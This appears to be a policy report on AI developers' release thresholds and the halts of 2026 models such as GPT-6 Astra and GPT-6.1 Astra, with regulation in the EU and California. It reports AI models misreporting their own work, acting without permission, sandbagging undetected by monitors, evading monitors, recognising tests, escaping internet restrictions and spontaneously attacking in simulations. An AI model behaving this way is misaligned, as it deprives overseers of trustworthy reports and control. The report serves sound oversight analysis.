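OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the access limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from using the model to strengthen their defences.

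### What the threshold caused and what the Hugging Face attack caused

OpenAI was already slowing down when it tested Astra. Some of Astra's training stopped because of the July attack on Hugging Face, although Astra had no part in it.

On its research computers, OpenAI first paused work that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided project by project what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning on models it intended to release.

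OpenAI gave slightly different explanations for that two-week pause. On August 18 it named both the attack and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. It told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). On September 1 it wrote that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its training systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls on training and evaluation after the attack, and further controls once it seemed Astra might be Critical. The later accounts are more specific and present the attack as the main cause of the pause.

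OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so this didn't directly delay the version released in September.

| What OpenAI did | Main cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research in which models could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Varied by project |
| Paused some training of models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
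| Held back its largest planned training run | Both | Until August 28 |
| Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security | Critical threshold | From August 7, until each project met the requirements |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | Critical threshold | Still in place at launch |
| Limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Critical threshold | From September 3 |

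An attack can also be evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, since one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have reached that level, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's rating at High. If the experts were right, the threshold should have stopped work before anyone tested Astra.

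OpenAI hasn't published its planned release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long the delay was. The Critical threshold can account for at most 27 days of it, from August 7 to September 3, and probably fewer, because Astra may not have been ready on August 7 and OpenAI was improving its security anyway. The company said the work on its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

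### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed it.

The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to the Journal's report, which Mowshowitz quotes. It didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even though that might be unsafe.

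Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, when a model gives up because a task gets hard. A model that stops to ask about every step is of little use, but one that never asks may do damage. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI decided that it had lost too much restraint.

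News reports described the decision differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that OpenAI had scrapped the release. "Cancelled" fits this version best, since OpenAI doesn't plan to sell it. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the cause of the problems and train later models from the same base. Much of the work could therefore still reach customers in those models.

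### Did a threshold stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

No published capability threshold required OpenAI to cancel the release, since the Preparedness Framework has none for honesty or for asking permission.

There may be an indirect link. A model at the Critical level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against criminals. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at that level, as GPT-6 Astra was, so bad results on behaviour would have made its safeguards harder to defend. But OpenAI's public explanation mentioned only its "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment.

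OpenAI had some cutoffs for behaviour before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it strengthened what it called its alignment "thresholds" and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. It hasn't published the passing scores, and it didn't give GPT-6.1 Astra's results when it announced the cancellation, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

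Results for OpenAI's other models give some clues about the kind of bar this was. One day after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives these results, where lower is better. (The article calls the third model just "Astra", but it appears to mean GPT-6 Astra.)

| | Failures in computer-use safety tests | Attempts to get around warnings |
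|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Not published |

GPT-6 Sol, which failed the warnings test 64.4% of the time, was already on sale when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI applied the same limit to every model, GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to fail even more often to exceed it. That seems unlikely, though nobody outside OpenAI can check. OpenAI may have added the test after GPT-6 Sol's launch, or it may set stricter limits for its most capable models, which would be sensible because they can do more damage.

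Alternatively, OpenAI may have required each model to behave at least as well as the one before it. It released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was much better than GPT-6 Sol on both tests, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra only partly fits that rule. In OpenAI's own tests, it behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also reported at launch that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The model was less likely to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to underperform secretly, the monitors didn't detect it. OpenAI released the model despite this decline and said it took the trend seriously.

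On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AISI published a less favourable result for GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's own. In simulations, the model spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). AISI tested different situations from OpenAI, so both sets of results may be right. But GPT-6 Astra would have failed if OpenAI had required it to do at least as well as its predecessors on AISI's test.

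### How GPT-6.2 Astra compared

OpenAI released its next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving work as an agent. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The later model's lapses may have been milder or rarer than the cancelled model's, but the passages Mowshowitz quotes compare it only with GPT-6 Astra.

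GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks similar alignment scores are a bad sign here, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to keep in line. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, and before the launch it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

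OpenAI doesn't seem to require every measure of honesty to stay level or improve. Its staff most likely looked at all the results and judged how serious the decline was, perhaps with some cutoffs to guide them. This fits Jain's description of looking for "the right line" between restraint and laziness. It would be a reasonable way to decide, but nobody outside OpenAI could predict whether a given model would pass.

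GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. It had crossed the thresholds for the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. OpenAI put it on sale less than two months after cancelling another model over its behaviour.

The cancellation left OpenAI's customers without a new top model for a month or two, during which they could use GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

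### The September training pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was highest-priority, the run continued for far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

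OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped letting them use tools. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on October 1.

This was a response to an incident. OpenAI didn't say the model had crossed a capability threshold, and it didn't publish a score that the model or its safeguards had to reach before training resumed. OpenAI said the model in the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

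OpenAI announced the pause and the cancellation within a few days of each other, and both concerned models that went beyond their instructions, so they are easy to confuse. The incident may have made the company less willing to accept such behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal product decision, saying the model would not have been good for users.

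A pause in training doesn't necessarily delay finished products. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, while the pause was still in force.

### Restrictions that no stated threshold required

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

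Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for hacking, so the company restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement. It withheld the whole model, whereas OpenAI later limited only GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities and soon offered the rest of the model to paying customers. About two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters.

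Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's staged release with Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. The similarity makes it harder to say how much OpenAI's threshold mattered, because Anthropic held back a strong hacking model without one and OpenAI might have done the same. But the threshold did give OpenAI a reason to disclose its doubts on August 7, long before it had resolved them.

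Companies were withholding models before any of them had a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay of almost nine months was longer than any later delay described here, although GPT-2 was far weaker than the models involved in those.

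OpenAI made a similar decision about an open-weight model in July 2025. Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety checks, saying the company couldn't take the model back once it was out, according to the Russian news site Rambler. An OpenAI vice-president also said the team needed more time to perfect the model, so safety may not have been the only reason. OpenAI hadn't announced that the model had reached a threshold. It released the model in early August, less than four weeks later.

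Governments can also limit a release. OpenAI at first restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol through a process it had worked out with the US government, which was preparing rules on AI and cybersecurity. OpenAI objected to making such restrictions normal practice because they kept the best tools from people who needed them, including security teams, but it accepted them in this case because it thought they were the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

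### What caused each halt

The cases fall into five groups by cause: a stated threshold, which the developer had published; an unpublished bar, which the developer says it applied but hasn't disclosed; a judgement made without either; an incident; and a government request or process.

| Case | Cause | What the developer held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Judgement | The full model | Almost nine months |
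| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Judgement | The whole release | Less than four weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Judgement | Public access | About two months, until a similar model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Government process | Wider access | Weeks, by OpenAI's forecast |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Incident, then also a stated threshold | Some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
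| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Stated threshold | The release, then its strongest hacking abilities | At most 27 days for the release |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Incident | Work with its most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unpublished bar | The whole release | Permanent for this version |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Stated thresholds | Access beyond trusted defenders | In stages from September 30 |

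Published thresholds briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra and led to a staged release for Gemini 4 Argon. They did not cause any of the longest delays or the only cancellation. The two training pauses would not count as halted releases under a strict definition, although the summer pause delayed some of Astra's training.

Some of these labels are open to dispute. The label "unpublished bar" relies on OpenAI's word that a bar existed before it saw GPT-6.1 Astra's results. Anyone who doubts that would move the case to "judgement", which would leave no release on the list that was stopped by a minimum safety score. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the bar and the date it was set.

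### Cancellations that nobody announced

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's description of GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case of a major AI company calling off a release over safety. Such cases are rare among those the public knows about, but unannounced cancellations can't be counted. Developers train many versions of a model, release only a few, and don't usually explain why they rejected the rest.

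If OpenAI had quietly rejected this version, trained another and called that one GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would have seen one release and no cancellation. The true number of halts is therefore probably higher than the public record shows, and some of the unreported ones may have involved a threshold. Altman's remark that the decision was normal suggests OpenAI may have made others like it.

Companies also choose how to explain the halts they announce, and may cite only safety when a model was also late or too expensive to run. There is no public evidence that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the explanation for its cancellation comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

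## Why do thresholds so rarely stop a release?

Eight explanations are plausible, and some are more reassuring than others. For example, a developer may have had its safeguards ready in time, or it may have changed the threshold. Several can apply to the same release.

### Developers prepare the safeguards in advance

Most capability thresholds call for safeguards, so a developer that has those safeguards ready has no reason to stop the release. Anthropic began preparing stricter protections about three months before it launched Claude Opus 4, and reported no delay.

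Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that once a company had publicly said a model would be unsafe without certain protections, it would work hard to have them ready in time, to avoid embarrassment.

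Karnofsky thinks this worked for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. The filters needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave those teams a shared goal. He has an interest in saying so, but he admits he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation, because OpenAI was still tightening its security when it found the model might be at the Critical level. GPT-5.3-Codex fits less well, because OpenAI released it with known jailbreaks and without all the internal safeguards that its framework appeared to require. A developer that decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient can call itself prepared at almost any point.

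### Developers fix problems before the final test

Developers test models throughout training and correct many faults before the launch decision. For example, OpenAI patched the seven universal attacks that AISI found in ChatGPT agent. Retraining can also be quick. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, said in September 2026 that version 6.1 already existed and could be trained largely within a week. At that speed, a developer that gets a bad result can often try again without missing its launch date.

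Fixing one problem in a model can bring back another. For example, making GPT-6.1 Astra more restrained could have brought back its predecessors' tendency to give up on hard tasks. Developers also can't fix problems their tests don't measure, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

### Unclear results lead to precautions

With Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, the developer couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, so it added safeguards and launched. This is a natural compromise when the evidence seems worrying but not strong enough to justify withholding a product.

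The same kind of doubt slowed GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The main difference was OpenAI's rule, which mostly requires safeguards before release at the High level but also requires them during development at the Critical level. An unclear result therefore doesn't have to favour release if the developer has attached a stricter duty to it.

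### Declaring a crossing can be expensive

When a requirement is strict, a developer has a reason not to conclude that it applies. Anthropic's old policy left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from theft by state-backed groups. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the capability thresholds for those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or offering models only in very limited settings.

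He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. This is one person's impression, and it supports the change he was arguing for, but few insiders have described the problem so openly.

Later events partly support his view. Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research only after it had dropped the implied promise to pause. However, METR thought the company's August Risk Report understated the acceleration, so making it easier for a company to declare that it has met a threshold doesn't guarantee a candid assessment.

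OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra is evidence against this explanation, because the rating called for a halt. But OpenAI confirmed the rating only after judging the protections adequate, so by then the halt was only a minor setback for the company.

### OpenAI rewrote its rule for High models

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. Staff were to run the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. The company called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

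Goldman and Kahn described OpenAI's limit as a promise not to release any model above medium risk, but the limit applied only to the score after safeguards. OpenAI could have released a model that scored high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its score to medium.

Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can release a model rated High once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This judgement replaced the second test score. OpenAI used the new rule three months later, for ChatGPT agent.

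OpenAI also changed what the levels meant, and not always in its own favour:

- **Hacking:** One route to Critical in 2023 required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many hardened critical systems, which is easier to reach. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on one browser and one operating system would have fallen far short of the old wording.
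- **Weapons:** In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon was Critical. Since 2025, helping novices make known biological or chemical threats has counted only as High. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a research topic without levels.
- **AI research:** In 2023, a model was High if it could do open-ended, original machine-learning work that was a significant step towards improving itself. In 2025, OpenAI moved AI research into a category of its own, where a High model needs stronger security but no new limits on release.
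- **Persuasion:** A model as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country was High in 2023. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules for its models and users, and by investigating misuse.

The change for AI research may have mattered most. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was High in this area under the current definition and probably would have been under the old one. Safeguards could hardly have lowered its score to Medium, because the test measures much the same coding skill that customers pay for. The 2023 rule would probably have prevented its release.

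OpenAI said it had dropped persuasion from its framework because it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are coherent, but they mean no level of persuasive ability can now trigger the framework's safeguards.

### Anthropic revised its policy eight times

Anthropic records every revision of its policy in a public changelog. Some versions added thresholds while removing other requirements.

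| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that could copy itself and survive alone would get more tests, not automatically stronger safeguards. Full tests were due every six months instead of three. | A threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
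| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause, the higher safety levels and the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. | A threshold for sabotage, and Risk Reports that also cover some internal models |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | A speed-up from AI no longer counts if a slowdown elsewhere cancels it out. Fewer staff have to receive the full Risk Reports. | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review. |

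Anthropic relaxed two of its testing rules after failing to follow them fully. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then doubled the interval between rounds. It had also promised a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in computing power, but one set of its tests wasn't designed to establish that margin. It dropped the sixfold figure, saying the science wasn't mature enough to support it. Both lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them itself.

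Version 3.0 also removed the lower AI-research threshold, which had covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold.

The timing looks suspicious, though Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, a year before that statement. But he also wanted to act before the "last possible moment", which he thought could come fairly soon. By his account, then, Anthropic rewrote its rules before they forced it to stop, because he thought the rules were bad.

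Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a statement that it was assessing hacking ability. GovAI notes that the company gave no reason.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise to pause?

Anthropic publicly cited the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might not be able to build alone. It says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

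Karnofsky argues more broadly against binding promises, because a company has to write them years ahead and may spend heavily on protections that do little good if it guesses wrong. He thinks the best targets are "ambitious but achievable". He says protection against jailbreaks met that description, but protection against the most capable states didn't.

He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic would have helped. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would have treated it as an opportunity. Without clear evidence of danger, he expects the public would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but doesn't think anyone can yet specify the right conditions for one.

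Critics reply that Anthropic broke a promise. In May 2025 Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A commenter under Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees said that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

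Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but says the company had always been able to revise the policy. The promise also had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

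GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer honesty about the limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argue that keeping the promise and using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the risk its own models added. They still think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk won't cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

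Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If not, dropping the promise to pause did little harm except to trust. Karnofsky's account gives some reason to think the promise had real force, because it describes pressure to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. There would have been much less pressure if everyone inside the company had expected it to ignore the rule or use the exception.

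He also predicted that no leading AI company would significantly pause or slow development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's brief, partial slowdown on GPT-6 Astra six months later mostly fits that prediction, though it shows that a threshold can have some effect.

### Executives keep the final say

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make the final release decisions, and they can also decide what an unclear rule means. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI decided that an unclear rule didn't require the disputed safeguards for internal use.

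However, discretion can also stop a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although none of its thresholds required it to, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that its framework doesn't cover. Discretion therefore helps explain why *thresholds* rarely stop releases, but not why so few releases are stopped for any reason. No publicly known case involves executives overruling advisers who wanted to block a launch, either because it hasn't happened or because nobody has reported it.

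### Competition makes waiting expensive

Both companies' policies account for competition. OpenAI's includes a clause on careless rivals, and Anthropic turned its strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the April 2025 revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but it leaves less time to investigate a strange result.

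Commercial pressure doesn't always lead to a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though competition with its rivals gave it good reason to go ahead. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, and confirmed the cancellation on the eve of its annual developer conference. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

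But OpenAI may not have lost much by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company could reuse the cancelled model's base. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* adds that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models were coming soon.

Releasing the model could also have hurt OpenAI's business. OpenAI was under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, and a US Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents later that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. An agent that misreports its own work might also drive customers away. OpenAI may therefore have had commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold the model.

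We also can't tell from one cancellation how often OpenAI chooses safety over a release, because it hasn't published the number of close calls. One cancellation in two close calls would suggest a cautious company, while one in forty would suggest that a model has to be very bad before OpenAI cancels it. A harder test would be whether OpenAI cancels a model it badly needs when it has no good substitute on sale and a rival is ahead.

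### Some cancellations may stay private

The public tends to hear about a halt when the developer has already announced the release or someone leaks the decision. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025, when its release was scheduled for the following week, so the company could hardly have stayed silent. OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

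Secrecy may therefore hide some halts, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds that developers did announce crossing so seldom led to a delay.

### A prepared developer, or a line set too high?

If two developers each launch five models on time, their records look identical from outside. But one may have had early versions that failed its safety tests and fixed them before each launch, while the other may have set its pass mark so low that no version ever failed.

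Three kinds of information would help to tell them apart:

- **Tests and scores published in advance.** Readers could then check whether a pass mark was demanding before they knew who had passed. The developer could also run each safeguard test on a model with its safeguards switched off. If that model passes too, the test shows nothing about the safeguards.
- **Dated revisions with reasons.** Anthropic's changelog makes it possible to see that the company narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Opus 4. A developer could add which of its current models the old rule would have affected, and apply looser rules only to models that it hasn't yet begun to test.
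- **Reported near misses.** These include versions that failed, launches that slipped and scores that fell just short of a threshold. Anthropic has published two such scores, from its biology trials of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

Near misses would be the most informative of these, because a threshold that matters should sometimes stop an early version of a model. Anthropic already gives its board quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken its policy. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how many versions failed a release test. That count would best show whether models pass because of good preparation or because the test is easy.

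## Can anyone outside the company check or enforce a threshold?

To check a threshold, an outsider needs to know which test the developer used and what score counted as passing, and needs access to the model to repeat the test. The developer must have set the passing score before seeing the results. Enforcement also requires a defined consequence for a model that fails, such as a fine or a ban on release.

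xAI's 2025 framework came close with its limit on dishonesty, because anyone could run the public MASK test on a released xAI model. But they could do so only after the launch, and the framework gave nobody outside xAI the power to act on a bad result.

The mechanisms in force in December 2026 each supply some of these things:

| Mechanism | Who chooses the test and score | Outside access to the model | If the model fails |
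|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The company, which must justify its choice | The regulator can demand it, and some independent evaluators get it | The company must not proceed, and the regulator can restrict sales or impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | The company | None required | Fines if the company broke its own framework |
| US federal review | The government, in secret | Voluntary, before release | Nothing stated publicly |
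| Tests by government institutes | The institute | Voluntary | Nothing automatic |
| Reviews by METR | METR | By agreement with the company | METR can publish its criticism |

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to deal with the risk of large-scale harm. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta didn't sign.

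That chapter requires companies to have something like a release threshold. For each major risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, and justify how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If it can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, it must fix the problem before going ahead, and withdraw or restrict the model if necessary.

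The code doesn't set the tiers or the tests, so a company can still choose a lenient threshold. But before launching a model, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The regulator can later check whether those conditions have arisen.

The code also requires at least one tier above any the model has reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its policy for the EU, had three tiers for hacking in May 2026. The top one has nearly the same wording as the Critical level that GPT-6 Astra reached in August. OpenAI would therefore need a fourth tier to satisfy the code, unless the full policy already has one. The rule stops a company from running out of thresholds, but it could comply by adding a tier that no model will reach for years.

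Even with the tiers, a lot depends on judgement. OpenAI compares test results with levels it has set in advance, but its conclusion "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says it "may" ask outside experts for their views. An inspector could check whether OpenAI ran the tests, but would struggle to prove a holistic judgement wrong.

The code's rules on outside access are stronger. Once a model is on the market, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. The company can skip all this for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

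The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

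The Commission took its first formal step on August 29, when the AI Office sent developers legally binding questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office didn't name the companies. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the models itself, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission hasn't publicly blocked a model.

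### California's law and the complaint against OpenAI

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. The law doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

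The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without the misalignment safeguards the framework requires at the High level in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards weren't necessary because its experts and its Safety Advisory Group believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work alone for long periods. But the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests.

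Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, so nobody outside the company could have challenged it beforehand.

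A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, as Nolan reported in February.

The case shows how laws that enforce a company's own promises give it a reason to write them vaguely. A company that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests breaks its promise if it blocks only 94%, while one that promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk can defend almost any result. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also thought that SB 53 set a low minimum standard, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

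Some states are starting to add outside checks. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California passed laws in autumn 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Voluntary testing by governments

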